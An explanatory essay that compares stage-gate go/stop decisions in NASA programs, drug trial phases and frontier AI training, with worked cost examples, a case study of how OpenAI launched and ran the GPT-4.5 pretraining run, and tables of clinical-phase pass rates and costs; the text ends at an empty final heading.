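# Stage-gate decisions in drug trials, chip tape-out and spaceflight, compared with frontier AI training runs

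## What a stage gate is and when it helps

A stage gate is a decision point between two stages of a project, where somebody reviews the evidence and the project continues, changes or stops. Drug companies, chip makers and space agencies rely on stage gates because they have to spend large sums before they know whether what they are developing will work. Their engineering has little in common, but they face a similar choice. They can commit the money now, or pay for a cheaper test first and commit only if the result looks good.

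AI laboratories face that choice when they start a frontier training run, which uses a large computing cluster for weeks or months to train one of the most capable models of its time. They cannot recover the computing time, and the model may turn out worse than they hoped. The older fields have made such decisions for decades, and their records may help a laboratory decide when to commit.

A gate decision can be wrong in two ways. A false go lets a project continue that will fail, and a false stop ends a project that would have succeeded. It is hard to keep both errors rare at once. A manager could avoid every false go by stopping every project, but would then stop all the good ones too, and approving everything has the opposite problem. Before any test, the best guide to a project's chances is the base rate, the share of comparable past projects that succeeded.

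Irreversibility is how hard a commitment is to undo. If a company could recover its money when a project failed, it would have little use for gates, because it could start every project and see which ones worked.

### From NASA's phases to Cooper's gates

Robert Seamans, NASA's associate administrator, advised the agency in July 1964 to plan every new project in phases, with separate contracts for studies, definition, prototype design and flight hardware. *On Mars*, a history of NASA's Mars exploration, attributes this partly to pressure from Congress. Members of Congress wanted tighter management after the probe Ranger 6 crashed into the Moon that February without sending back any of its 3,000 planned pictures.

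In October 1965 NASA issued a formal directive that set out four phases: advanced studies, project definition, design, and development with operations. According to *Program Planning and Authorization*, a chapter of the history *Managing NASA in the Apollo Era*, the agency had phased its planning all along, and the Air Force had a similar scheme. The directive mainly made practice more uniform and gave senior managers four points at which to intervene instead of three. Detailed instructions took until August 1968. NASA's *Phased Project Planning Guidelines* (1968) give the purpose as providing an adequate basis for deciding how far to commit. Project Production Institute's *Stage Gate* counts five stages in NASA's process, although the directive has four. It also notes an earlier root in 1958, when American cost engineers defined four types of cost estimate that roughly matched the stages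 of a project.

Cost growth gave NASA a practical reason to want the early phases. The costs of four spacecraft programs begun in 1959 and 1960, including the Surveyor Moon lander, grew by a factor of four to five, mainly because nobody had settled the design when the work began. The satellites Relay, Syncom and ATS, which engineers had designed before NASA started the project, cost only 1.1 to 1.3 times the first estimate. The comparison is rough, since Relay and Syncom were also among the cheapest projects on NASA's list, and simple projects may be easier both to design early and to price. Early design work could make a cost estimate more accurate only if engineers could settle the design before NASA committed to building.

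Phasing also made projects easier to stop. NASA tried the procedure early on Voyager, a planned Mars landing unrelated to the later Voyager probes to the outer planets. In 1965 the Mariner 4 flyby showed that the Martian atmosphere was much thinner than designers had assumed, with a surface pressure of 4 to 7 millibars instead of 10 to 30, so they had to throw out every proposal for a landing capsule. NASA put off the next phase and later moved the landing to 1973, and in 1967 Congress cut the money. *On Mars* calls phased planning "a double-edged management tool" because clear decision points also make it possible to redirect or end a project, and both happened to Voyager.

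The name "stage gate" came from business. Robert Cooper, a professor at McMaster University, studied how companies bring new products to market. In *The Stage-Gate Model*, he dates the term's first appearance in print to 1988. *Stage-gate systems* (Cooper, 1990) presented the method as a tool for managing new products. In *Perspective third-generation new product processes* (Cooper, 1994), he called NASA's 1960s process the first generation and stage-gate systems the second, and conceded that the second was too slow and too bureaucratic.

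In Cooper's model, a gate stands before each stage. The project team brings deliverables agreed on in advance, and senior managers judge them against fixed criteria. The managers can choose go, kill, hold or recycle, where recycle sends the team back to do more work. A go decision comes with money and staff for the next stage, which the managers control. Cooper compares the process to five-card stud poker, in which the bets rise as the players learn more. His firm sells the method, so his claims about its benefits deserve some caution, but the definition does not depend on them.

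The option to hold is useful when the evidence is too weak to justify either a go or a stop. *A flexible multi-metric Bayesian framework for decision-making* includes simulations of a drug trial that compares several treatments and checks them partway through. With 20 patients on a poor treatment, the decision rule stopped it only about 45% of the time but never gave it a go. In the remaining cases the rule held, which avoided a false go but required more patients and time.

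### A worked example

Suppose a project costs 100 and one in five succeeds. Ten projects cost 1,000 and yield two successes, so each success costs 500.

Now the company adds a test that costs 5 per project. Based on the results, managers stop 70% of the projects that would have failed and, by mistake, 10% of those that would have succeeded. Out of every 100 projects, 24 of the 80 that would have failed and 18 of the 20 that would have succeeded pass the gate, so 42 continue. The company spends 500 on tests and 4,200 on projects, an average of 47 for each project it started, and gets 18 successes at about 261 each. The test nearly halves the cost of a success, even though more than half of the projects that pass it still fail.

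*Torching the Haystack* (2013) reaches a similar result for drugs with a fuller model, in which dropping failing products early reduces both the expected cost and the expected time to market.

The gain shrinks if the test gets worse or dearer:

| Cost of test | Failures stopped | Successes wrongly stopped | Projects that go on | Average spend | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | – | 100% | 100 | 500 |
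| 5 | 70% | 10% | 42% | 47 | 261 |
| 5 | 50% | 30% | 54% | 59 | 421 |
| 5 | 40% | 40% | 60% | 65 | 542 |
| 25 | 70% | 10% | 42% | 67 | 372 |
| 48 | 70% | 10% | 42% | 90 | 500 |

A simple rule lies behind these figures. Call the project's cost K and the base rate of success p. Without a test, the company loses K × (1 − p) on failures for each project it starts, which here is 80. Let f be the share of failing projects that get a false go, and m the share of good projects that get a false stop. The test lowers the cost of a success only if its own price is below

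K × (1 − p) × (1 − f − m)

In the example, the limit is 100 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.3 − 0.1), or 48, so the test could cost almost half as much as the project before the gain disappeared. If the test is no better than a coin toss at telling good projects from bad, f and m add up to 1 and the limit is zero. The limit also depends on the base rate. If 95% of projects succeed, it falls to 3, and the 5-unit test costs more than it saves.

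The rule assumes that a failing project spends its whole budget. The more money a company can save by stopping a failing project partway, the less an early test is worth. For example, if failure always becomes obvious halfway and the company can stop there and keep the other 50, a success costs 300 without a test, and the most the company should pay for a test drops from 48 to 24.

### Which mistake costs more

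Cost per success leaves out the value of projects that the gate stopped but that would have succeeded. A company with plenty of candidates can ignore this. With 1,000 to spend, it can test about 21 projects instead of funding 10 untested, and expect 3.8 successes instead of 2. A company with only ten candidates spends 470 and gets 1.8 successes on average. It saves 530 but loses 0.2 successes, which is a bad trade if a success is worth more than 2,650.

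*The statistical interpretation of pilot trials* describes a go/no-go decision as a hurdle that designers can set low or high depending on the stage of development. In drug trials, the hurdle is arguably set at the wrong level. Burt, Button and colleagues (2017), in *The Burden of the “False‐Negatives” in Clinical Development*, simulated 100 drugs entering Phase II, where companies test whether a drug works, using perhaps 200 patients. They assumed that 25 of the drugs worked and that typical Phase II trials are so small that they miss half of these. The larger Phase III trials missed a few more, so only 10.1 of the 25 passed both phases.

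The simulation then varied the gate:

- Phase II trials large enough to catch 80% of the working drugs about doubled the cost of that stage. They brought 16.2 drugs through and raised profit by 52%.
- Stricter trials, which cut the chance of passing a useless drug from 5% to 1%, brought through no extra drugs and lowered profit by 13%.
- The most profitable setting let 20% of the useless drugs into Phase III and missed only 5% of the working ones, which reverses the usual priorities.

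These results depend on an assumed return of $2.5 billion per successful drug, against a Phase III cost of $163 million, so false stops were bound to look expensive. When the researchers assumed that only 10% of the drugs worked, the larger trials paid off only if the cost per patient was fairly low. They also treated every failed trial as ending the drug's development, although companies sometimes continue despite weak evidence.

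A useless drug that gets a false go moves on to a bigger trial and fails there, where everyone can see it. Nobody tests a working drug again after a false stop, so the company never learns of its mistake. Any organization that judges its gates by its own records will therefore see most of its false goes and few of its false stops.

### Why gates fail to stop projects

This assumes that managers act on the test, and often they don't. The usual reason is sunk cost, meaning money already spent that no decision can bring back. It should not affect the decision. If finishing a project costs another 40 and the result will be worth 30, finishing is a mistake whether the company has spent 10 or 1,000. But managers who have spent 1,000 have more to explain if they stop, so they resist a late gate more than they would have resisted the same gate earlier.

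Incentives can have the same effect even when little money has gone in. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, attribute part of the problem to a conflict between shareholders and the managers of young drug firms, who are reluctant to abandon their only viable candidate. In a sample of 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002, firms without a successful drug behind them were more likely to move a candidate from Phase I, the first trials in people, to Phase II. Established firms with several products dropped unpromising drugs more readily. Some of this may be reasonable because, as with the company that has only ten candidates, a false stop does more harm when the firm has nothing to replace the project. But the pattern was stronger at young firms with large cash reserves, which suggests that managers continued partly because they had the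 money to do so.

Some gates also fail because nobody decides anything at them. McKinsey's *Make milestones matter with ‘decision gates’*, a consultancy's pitch rather than a neutral survey, describes many gate meetings as little more than reviews of how mature the product is.

By the late 1960s, a NASA approval could need 25 or 30 people to agree and take a year, and James Webb, the agency's administrator, did not think he knew what he was approving when he signed. The Apollo fire of 1967 had shown how many problems could stay hidden in the organization. *Program Planning and Authorization* recounts that Webb routed project approvals through one official, Harold Finger, who had to be able to refuse to sign. Finger saw the temptation to let the program offices do as they pleased, but said that doing so often would mean NASA no longer had a system.

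### Five questions for every case

The same five questions apply to a drug trial, a chip, a launch and a training run.

1. What does the next stage cost, relative to the test before it? A test at 5% of the project's price can be quite poor and still pay for itself. A test at half the price has to be very good. The ratio can also change quickly. PDMA's *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*, from the Product Development and Management Association, argues that AI has cut prototyping and testing from months to days, and that gates should now aim at learning quickly.
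2. How well does the test predict? Researchers call this predictive validity: how closely results on a cheap stand-in, such as a mouse or a small model, track results in the setting that matters. A faster test is no help if its results don't carry over.
3. Can anyone read partial results before all the money is spent? If so, the project itself does some of the work of a test, and a separate one is worth less.
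4. What does a wrong go cost, and what does a wrong stop cost? The answer sets how strict the gate should be. Money is not always the right measure, since a wrong go in crewed spaceflight can kill the crew.
5. Who decides, and who can refuse? NASA's flight readiness reviews, for example, require each responsible team to state whether a mission is ready to launch. It matters whether the person who can say no also answers for the schedule, and whether a refusal actually holds the project back.

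## How a frontier training run is committed: OpenAI's GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025, after about two years of work. OpenAI (2025) called it the company's "largest and most knowledgeable model yet". Few laboratories talk about how they launch a run, but in April 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recorded a discussion with Alex Paino, Amin Tootoonchian and Daniel Selsam, who had worked on GPT-4.5. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* is a set of machine-made notes on the recording, and Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes longer passages and adds comments. Both rely on OpenAI's account of its own work, given after the model's release.

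### What a pretraining run does

A language model is a mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Pretraining sets these numbers. In each step, the model predicts every word, or piece of a word, in a batch of text from the ones before it. The training program then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. A frontier run repeats this step for weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips, which must stay synchronized.

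Engineers track progress by the loss, a number that falls as the model's predictions improve. They care most about the loss on text the model has not trained on, because a model can lower its loss on its training text by memorizing it. Unseen text is hard to find when the training data covers much of the internet. According to the passages Lockwood quotes, OpenAI's best test set was its own internal codebase, which had never been public.

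Loss also falls in a regular way as models grow, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. They train several smaller models, fit a curve to the losses, and use it to forecast the loss of a much larger one. A laboratory may spend hundreds of millions of dollars based on this forecast.

Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI used example answers, human ratings and some new techniques that it did not describe in detail.

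The launch of a pretraining run settles some choices more firmly than others:

| Choice at launch | What engineers can do about it later |
|---|---|
| Architecture (the model's size and internal layout) | Very little. Most changes would mean starting again, because the trained parameters would no longer fit. |
| Data | Change what the model reads from then on, but not what it has already learned. |
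| Cluster | Replace broken machines and make the software faster. |
| Schedule (the number of steps, and how quickly the adjustments shrink) | Change it, at some cost, since the planners chose the model's size to suit the original length. |
| Training code | Fix bugs and improve speed at any point. |

Checkpoints make most of the later changes practical. A checkpoint holds the parameters at one moment, plus whatever else the training program needs to resume. After a crash, engineers restart from the latest one. If the loss goes wrong, they can return to an earlier checkpoint, or start a second run from it with one setting changed and compare the two runs.

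When a training run crashes, it loses the computing time spent since the last checkpoint. Suppose a run saves a checkpoint every 100 steps. If it crashes at random once in 1,000 steps on average, it will repeat about 5% of its work. If it crashes once in 100 steps on average, it needs about 173 steps of work for every 100 it keeps. Saving more often reduces the loss, but each save also takes time.

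### Two years of preparation

The project began about two years before the discussion, when the team knew that a big new computing cluster was coming and started to plan a model for it. Companies have to commit to clusters early. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks computing in AI, estimates that a company needs about half a year to buy tens of thousands of chips and one to two years to build a data center for more. It expects investors to expand roughly tenfold at a time and look at the returns before they pay for the next expansion.

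A laboratory makes its largest purchase, the computing cluster, long before it launches a run, and it keeps the cluster if it cancels the run. Launching the run commits months of cluster time and ties up staff. GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people and, by the team's account, almost all of OpenAI's effort.

OpenAI treats each whole number in the GPT series as a hundredfold increase, so the half step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 stands for a tenfold one (10 × 10 = 100). The team also described the goal as a model ten times smarter than GPT-4, which is much harder to check.

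De-risking started about a year before training and included what the team called "very large de-risking runs", partly to test the training recipe. Some changes that improve a small model stop helping as the model grows, so OpenAI introduced changes in a careful sequence and ran studies at increasing sizes to see which benefits lasted. The sequence matters because if ten changes go in together and the result disappoints, nobody can tell which one caused the problem.

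Six to nine months before the launch, the people designing GPT-4.5 began working closely with those building the computing systems, so that the architecture would suit the hardware. No single cluster had enough chips for the model. Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the company couldn't have used the GPT-4 system as it was, because it had to train across several clusters and change how its software managed the state of the run.

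A smaller run can test that software but can't reproduce the full number of machines. If each machine breaks down once in three years, a test on 100 machines will have a failure about every eleven days, and a run on 10,000 machines will have nine a day. The team reported that the number and variety of failures grew with scale.

### Launching with known problems

OpenAI launched the run with known, unsolved problems. According to Deciphr AI, the team said that it almost always starts runs this way, and that the difficulty is avoiding "unreasonably" long delays. This approach is defensible because an idle cluster is expensive, and if some faults only appear at full scale, more months of small tests will not find them. Engineers can also fix code during a run and restart from a checkpoint, so an open problem at launch need not ruin the result.

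The same reasoning could justify almost any launch, though. If a team always starts with open problems, the decision depends on separating the problems it can fix during the run from those it can't, such as a poor choice of architecture. The de-risking runs were most valuable for the problems that couldn't be fixed later, since a mistake there would have ruined the whole run.

The early weeks of training went badly. The run used a new generation of hardware, and new hardware breaks down more often until engineers learn its faults. The team's status tracker at first estimated that the run would take about two years to finish. Lockwood infers that training was going far more slowly than planned. The engineers then solved several of the problems, training sped up sharply, and the estimate fell to a workable length. Some changes they made during the run also helped more than they had expected.

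A manager who looked only at the tracker in those weeks would have had good reason to stop the run, but it would probably have been a false stop. The delay came from faults that engineers could repair and from failure rates that fall as new hardware is used. Someone who had seen earlier clusters start up would have known to discount the first estimate.

One fault was much harder to find. It crashed the run between once in a hundred steps and once in a thousand, which is rare enough to ignore. Engineers saw several symptoms that looked unrelated and voted on the likely causes, and the real one got the fewest votes. It was a bug in a simple summation function in PyTorch, a widely used software library that OpenAI had not written. OpenAI mostly ran its own code for the heavy calculations and used PyTorch's version only in unusual cases, so it ran code that most other users never reached. Fixing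 the bug cleared all the symptoms.

Short tests often miss faults like this. If a crash happens on average once in 1,000 steps, a 500-step test has about a 60% chance of finishing without one.

For the rest of the run, people spent much of their time watching loss curves and other statistics for unexpected trends. One participant compared interpreting the noisy signals to reading tea leaves. When something looked really bad, it turned out to be fine about half the time. The team thought this was about right, since fewer false alarms would have meant that they weren't looking closely enough. If they had stopped the run at every alarm, about half the stops would have been unnecessary. Pausing to investigate takes hours or days of cluster time, while abandoning the run would have wasted all the time spent on it, so the team could investigate problems readily without being quick to abandon the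 run.

### How the result compared with the plan

The run seems to have met the forecast that justified it. The team said that the loss had scaled predictably, and that the small improvement in it gave the model more common sense and a better grasp of nuance. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, that GPT-4.5 was proof that "we can continue the scaling paradigm". The team and Chen had an interest in calling the run a success, but an outside estimate supports their view. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, by the blogger tmychow, relates the benchmark scores of eight Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024 to their training compute, and extends the line to a model with ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 scored on the line or slightly above it. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the trend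 comes from another company's models.

The commercial results were worse. Altman's team said people liked the model much more than the team had expected, but Lockwood calls it "not very interesting" and not worth the cost of running. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI charged 15 to 30 times as much for it as for GPT-4o, an earlier and smaller model, and had not decided whether to keep offering it to developers in the long term. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, says he believes OpenAI found the model worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from its rival Anthropic, and saw this as "a big disaster". This is an outsider's interpretation, but it fits what OpenAI did next.

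The scaling law gave OpenAI a rough forecast of how well the model would predict text, but not of what customers would pay for the improvement or what competitors would be selling by the time the run finished. A plan based on an accurate loss forecast could therefore still be wrong.

OpenAI had a formal gate, but it came after most of the spending. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card*, the safety report published with the release, rates the model's dangerous capabilities on a scale from low to critical. Under the company's rules at the time, it could release only models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place, and could continue developing only those that scored high or below. GPT-4.5 passed, scoring medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and low for cybersecurity and autonomy. A higher score could have blocked its release, but OpenAI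 would already have used the compute. In 2026 OpenAI went further and held back training itself on safety grounds.

### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute

While the project was under way, developers found a cheaper way to build a good model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) dates this to around September 2024, when new methods made post-training much more effective. The methods produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Until then, most developers had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, so they could triple post-training compute for very little money. Epoch estimates that this helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute.

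As a rough illustration, Epoch compares a model that takes $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training with one that uses the new methods to reach the same performance for $20 million and $2 million, about a ninth of the total. GPT-4.5 may have cost more than the first model, since Epoch also suggests a figure slightly below the roughly $500 million that xAI spent on Grok 4.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch thinks OpenAI chose a smaller model because large ones are slow and expensive to experiment on, because it lacked enough good post-training data, and because Anthropic was winning customers with better coding models. The smaller model, GPT-5, came out in August 2025. Epoch estimates that it was the first GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor, and GPT-4.5 was probably an earlier attempt at GPT-5. Epoch expected GPT-6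 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

This makes it hard to say whether the decision to launch GPT-4.5 was a false go. The project was about a year and a half old when the new methods appeared, and no de-risking run could have tested for them. The large model may also have had uses beyond its own sales. Epoch notes that a developer can use a large model to write training text for a smaller one, in which case some of the large model's cost should be counted toward the smaller one.

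### The share of compute that goes to final runs

The saving on GPT-5 applied only to the final training run. Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably cost more to develop in total than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI was spending more on experiments. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), also published by Epoch, estimates the share of R&D compute spending that went to final training runs at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The OpenAI figures come from press reports of its finances. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

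| Company | Period | Spending on research compute | Share spent on final runs of released models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu converted the compute behind each model to dollars using assumed chip prices and an assumed efficiency. These estimates have large errors. About 40% of MiniMax's total for final runs comes from a single video model, whose cost they could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without that family of models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, but this figure is too low because they could not also exclude the research that went into those models.

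The other 90% at OpenAI covers basic research and the production of artificial training data as well as testing before a launch, and Denain and Wu don't separate out the de-risking runs. Many experiments also serve several later models. The worked example in the first section, where a test stopped being worthwhile at 48% of the project's cost, assumed that the test only informed one decision. Much of a laboratory's experimenting also improves the model, so the laboratory may reasonably spend several times the cost of the final run on experiments.

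The remainder also covers models that a company trained and never released. If OpenAI had abandoned a large run in 2024, its cost would have counted as research, so we can't infer from a small share for final runs how often large runs fail.

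## Drug trial phases and how many drugs pass each one

Drug companies leave a much better record of their failures than AI laboratories do. American law has required them to register most of their trials since 2007, and data firms such as Citeline follow each drug from its first trial until its maker wins approval or gives up. A company can use these records to estimate how many drugs it has to start testing, and roughly how much it has to spend, to get one approved.

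### What each phase tests

Researchers first test a new drug on cells and animals. To test it on people in the United States, the sponsor (the company that runs and pays for the trials) must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The application has to include animal data and evidence on toxicity, according to *Step 3*, the FDA's public guide to clinical research. Many drugs that work in animals fail in patients, so sponsors enroll more people in stages.

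Phase I mainly tests safety. Researchers watch for side effects and look for a tolerable dose. Phase II gives the drug to patients with the disease and is usually the first serious test of whether it works. *Exploring regulatory flexibility to create novel incentives to optimize drug discovery* gives typical sizes of 20 to 80 people for Phase I and 100 to 300 for Phase II. Phase III compares the drug with existing treatments or a placebo in 300 to 3,000 patients, enough to show less common side effects.

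*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates averages for each phase, partly from thousands of trial contracts signed between 2000 and 2018. The costs are in 2018 dollars.

| Stage | People per trial | Length | Cost per drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 51 | 28 months | $7.1 million |
| Phase II | 235 | 34 months | $21.0 million |
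| Phase III | 630 | 38 months | $89.3 million |
| FDA review | – | 16 months | $2.6 million |

The cost of a phase is the number of trials times the patients per trial times the cost per patient. A Phase III patient costs less than a Phase I participant, at about $53,000 compared with $81,000. Phase III is expensive because sponsors run two or three such trials for each drug, with nearly 1,700 patients in total. The model leaves out the costs of developing a manufacturing process and building a plant, as Sertkaya and Berger (2024) note in *Drug Development*, a longer government report on it.

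The phases overlap. Phase I lasts 28 months on average, but Phase II starts about 17 months after Phase I begins, so sponsors often decide whether to proceed based on early results. With this overlap, a drug takes about seven years from its first human trial to approval. More recent figures are longer. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), by an executive at IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers, puts clinical development at 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024. It attributes much of the delay to gaps between trials, including slow decisions about whether to continue.

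Between phases, the sponsor mostly makes that decision. The FDA can halt a trial that it considers unsafe, but it doesn't choose which drugs are worth the cost of a Phase III trial. The sponsor can also stop a trial at a planned interim analysis. After Phase III, the sponsor decides whether to file for approval, and the FDA decides whether the evidence is good enough for the drug to go on sale.

### How many drugs pass

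*Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) gives Citeline's pass rates for 2014 to 2023, from 10,954 development programs. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) lists the rates from two earlier analyses. The last column is the likelihood of approval, the chance that a drug entering Phase I will be approved. It is the product of the four pass rates.

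| Period | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III | Filing | Likelihood of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2011 | 64% | 32% | 60% | 83% | 10.4% |
| 2011–2020 | 52.0% | 28.9% | 57.8% | 90.6% | 7.9% |
| 2014–2023 | 47.3% | 28.0% | 55.0% | 91.8% | 6.7% |

At the newest rates, companies have to start about 15 drugs in Phase I to get one approval. About 7 of them reach Phase II and 2 reach Phase III. *Comparison of Research Spending on New Drug Approvals* used older rates, at which one approval took 8.5 trials in Phase I, 5.1 in Phase II and 1.8 in Phase III. Most of the extra failures at the newest rates are therefore in Phase I.

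A drug passes Phase I or II when its sponsor moves it to the next phase, so the pass rates depend on company decisions as well as on the drugs. Chancellor calls a lack of market potential one of the leading reasons for dropping a drug. Wrongly dropping a good drug also lowers the pass rate as much as dropping a useless one.

This makes the fall in Phase I hard to interpret. Sponsors moved over 75% of drugs on from Phase I in 2006–08 and fewer than 40% in 2021–23. Chancellor attributes the fall to sponsors enrolling more patients in Phase I, looking for early signs that the drug works, and dropping the weak ones before the bigger trials. If that fully explained the fall, the remaining drugs should do better in Phase II, but the Phase II and Phase III rates fell too. Either the stricter gate does little to separate good drugs from bad ones, or drugs have become harder to develop. Chancellor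 leans toward the second explanation and suggests that companies have already used up many of the easier targets. Companies also test more cancer drugs than they used to, and these have only a 4.7% likelihood of approval. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, a summary by Citeline's parent company, acknowledges that earlier stopping doesn't fully explain the drop.

### What one approval costs

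Together, the costs from Sertkaya and colleagues and the pass rates from Citeline show where the money is spent. All amounts are in millions of 2018 dollars.

| Stage | Drugs entering per approval | Cost per drug | Total cost | Part spent on drugs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 15.0 | 7.1 | 106.2 | 99.1 |
| Phase II | 7.1 | 21.0 | 148.5 | 127.5 |
| Phase III | 2.0 | 89.3 | 176.9 | 87.6 |
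| Filing | 1.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| All stages | | | 434.4 | 314.4 |

A single drug that passed every phase would cost $120 million, so failures account for nearly three quarters of the total cost. Phase III is the most expensive phase, but failed drugs account for more spending in Phase II, because five of the seven drugs that enter it stop there.

The calculation is rough because it assumes that a failing drug costs as much in each phase as a successful one. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018) report in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* that Phase II trials of drugs that go no further end about eight months earlier than the others, so the true loss in that phase may be smaller.

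The likelihood of approval is most sensitive to the Phase II rate. Suppose that one pass rate rose by ten percentage points and the others stayed the same:

| Change | Approvals per 100 drugs entering Phase I | Cost per approval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | $434 million |
| Phase I from 47% to 57% | 8.1 | $416 million |
| Phase II from 28% to 38% | 9.1 | $367 million |
| Phase III from 55% to 65% | 7.9 | $368 million |

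A higher Phase III success rate would save as much money per approval, since each Phase III failure also wastes the money spent on earlier phases. But it would add fewer new drugs, and a sponsor that wants fewer Phase III failures has to make better decisions at the end of Phase II anyway.

How good those decisions are depends on how many working drugs they stop. If sponsors skipped Phase II and sent all seven drugs that leave Phase I straight into Phase III, the trials would cost about $632 million, compared with $325 million for the two phases now. If Phase II never stops a drug that works, the extra money would buy nothing. But if it wrongly stops half of the working drugs, as Burt and colleagues assumed, skipping it would produce two approvals at about $316 million each, slightly less than today. No sponsor could do this, because Phase II also helps to find the right dose, and thousands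 more patients would take useless drugs. Still, Phase II may save much less than it appears to by stopping five drugs out of seven.

Pass rates also change the cost per approval, even if each trial costs the same. At the older pass rates that Sertkaya and colleagues used, where one in eight drugs entering Phase I won approval, the same trials would cost about $315 million per approval instead of $434 million.

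Published totals are higher because they include more costs. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that developing one successful drug, from laboratory work through post-approval studies, costs $172.7 million. Adding the cost of failures raises this to $515.8 million. Adding the 11% a year that the company could have earned by investing the money elsewhere brings it to $879.3 million. Laboratory and animal work is 7% of the first figure but 40% of the last, because companies do this work on many drugs that fail, and pay for it years before they can sell anything.

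Other researchers started from company accounts and found higher costs. *Spending on Phased Clinical Development of Approved Drugs* cites estimates of $457 million and $499 million for what industry spends per drug on the three phases. BioPharma Dive reported an analysis that put the cost of a new drug, including failures, at a median of $985 million and a mean of $1.3 billion, while an earlier estimate from confidential company data was nearly $3 billion. James (2025) describes a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which a few extremely expensive drugs raised the mean well above the median.

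Estimates of the cost ratio between phases vary less than estimates of the totals. Phase III costs about four times as much as Phase II in the contract data, and about three times as much in *Spending on Phased Clinical Development of Approved Drugs*, which examined company spending on 60 drugs. Phase II is therefore an expensive way to test whether a drug should go on to Phase III.

### Why other estimates are higher

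Several researchers find a likelihood of approval about twice Citeline's. Wong and colleagues got both the higher and the lower figure from the same 2000–2015 data, depending on the method.

| Estimate | What counts as one project | Method | Likelihood of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chancellor | One drug for one disease | Multiply the phase rates | 6.7% |
| Wong and colleagues | One drug for one disease | Multiply the phase rates | 6.9% |
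| Wong and colleagues | One drug for one disease | Trace each project's path | 13.8% |
| Wong and colleagues | One drug for its lead disease | Trace each project's path | 21.6% |
| Schuhmacher and colleagues | One drug, until its first approval | Divide approvals by drugs tested | 14.3% |

The two methods give different pass rates because some trial records are missing. Suppose 100 drugs enter Phase II and 30 go on to Phase III, but the database lacks the Phase II records of 15 of those 30. Counting only the recorded transitions gives 15 passes out of 85 drugs, or 18%. Wong and colleagues reason that a drug in Phase III must have passed Phase II, so they count the missing 15 as passes and get the correct rate of 30%.

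Their method has the opposite weakness, because a drug that failed in an unrecorded trial never turns up later. Suppose 30 of 100 drugs pass a phase, and the database lacks half of the records at random, 15 passes and 35 failures. Counting recorded transitions gives the right answer, 15 out of 50, or 30%. Adding back the missing passes but not the missing failures gives 30 out of 65, or 46%. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that they assume fairly complete records. If their data had both kinds of gap, the true rate would lie between 6.9% and 13.8%. Their rates for single phases need extra care, because *Corrigendum* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) corrected several of them after a spreadsheet error.

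The success rate also depends on whether it is counted by drug or by disease. If a company tests one drug against five diseases and wins approval for one, its success rate is 20% by disease and 100% by drug. Schuhmacher and colleagues count by drug. They compared 274 first approvals with 2,092 drugs that 18 large companies tested between 2006 and 2022. Their 14.3% success rate is the average of the 18 companies' rates, so a company with few drugs counts as much as one with many. Dividing all the approvals by all the drugs gives 13.1%.

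They also left out small companies, which may take more risks and have less experience. But about 65% of the new drugs that large companies got approved between 2015 and 2021 came from outside, mostly from biotech firms. When a large company buys a drug that has already done well in early trials, its count includes that success but not the similar drugs that failed at small firms. The 14.3% is therefore probably too high.

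A high rate doesn't necessarily mean a better company either. AbbVie had the lowest rate of the 18 companies, at 8.1%, but it sold Humira, an anti-inflammatory drug that brought in nearly $200 billion between 2002 and 2023. AbbVie won approval for Humira in a dozen adult and childhood conditions, but the method counts only a drug's first approval.

Citeline's figure is the closer match for a sponsor about to test one drug against one disease, but success rates vary widely around that average. Chancellor gives 19.1% for blood diseases and 4.5% for respiratory ones. Wong and colleagues found 10.3% for programs that chose patients by a biomarker, a measurable sign such as a gene mutation, and 5.5% for the rest. The advantage disappeared when they included trials meant to evaluate new biomarkers.

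### Steady rates and AI-enabled programs

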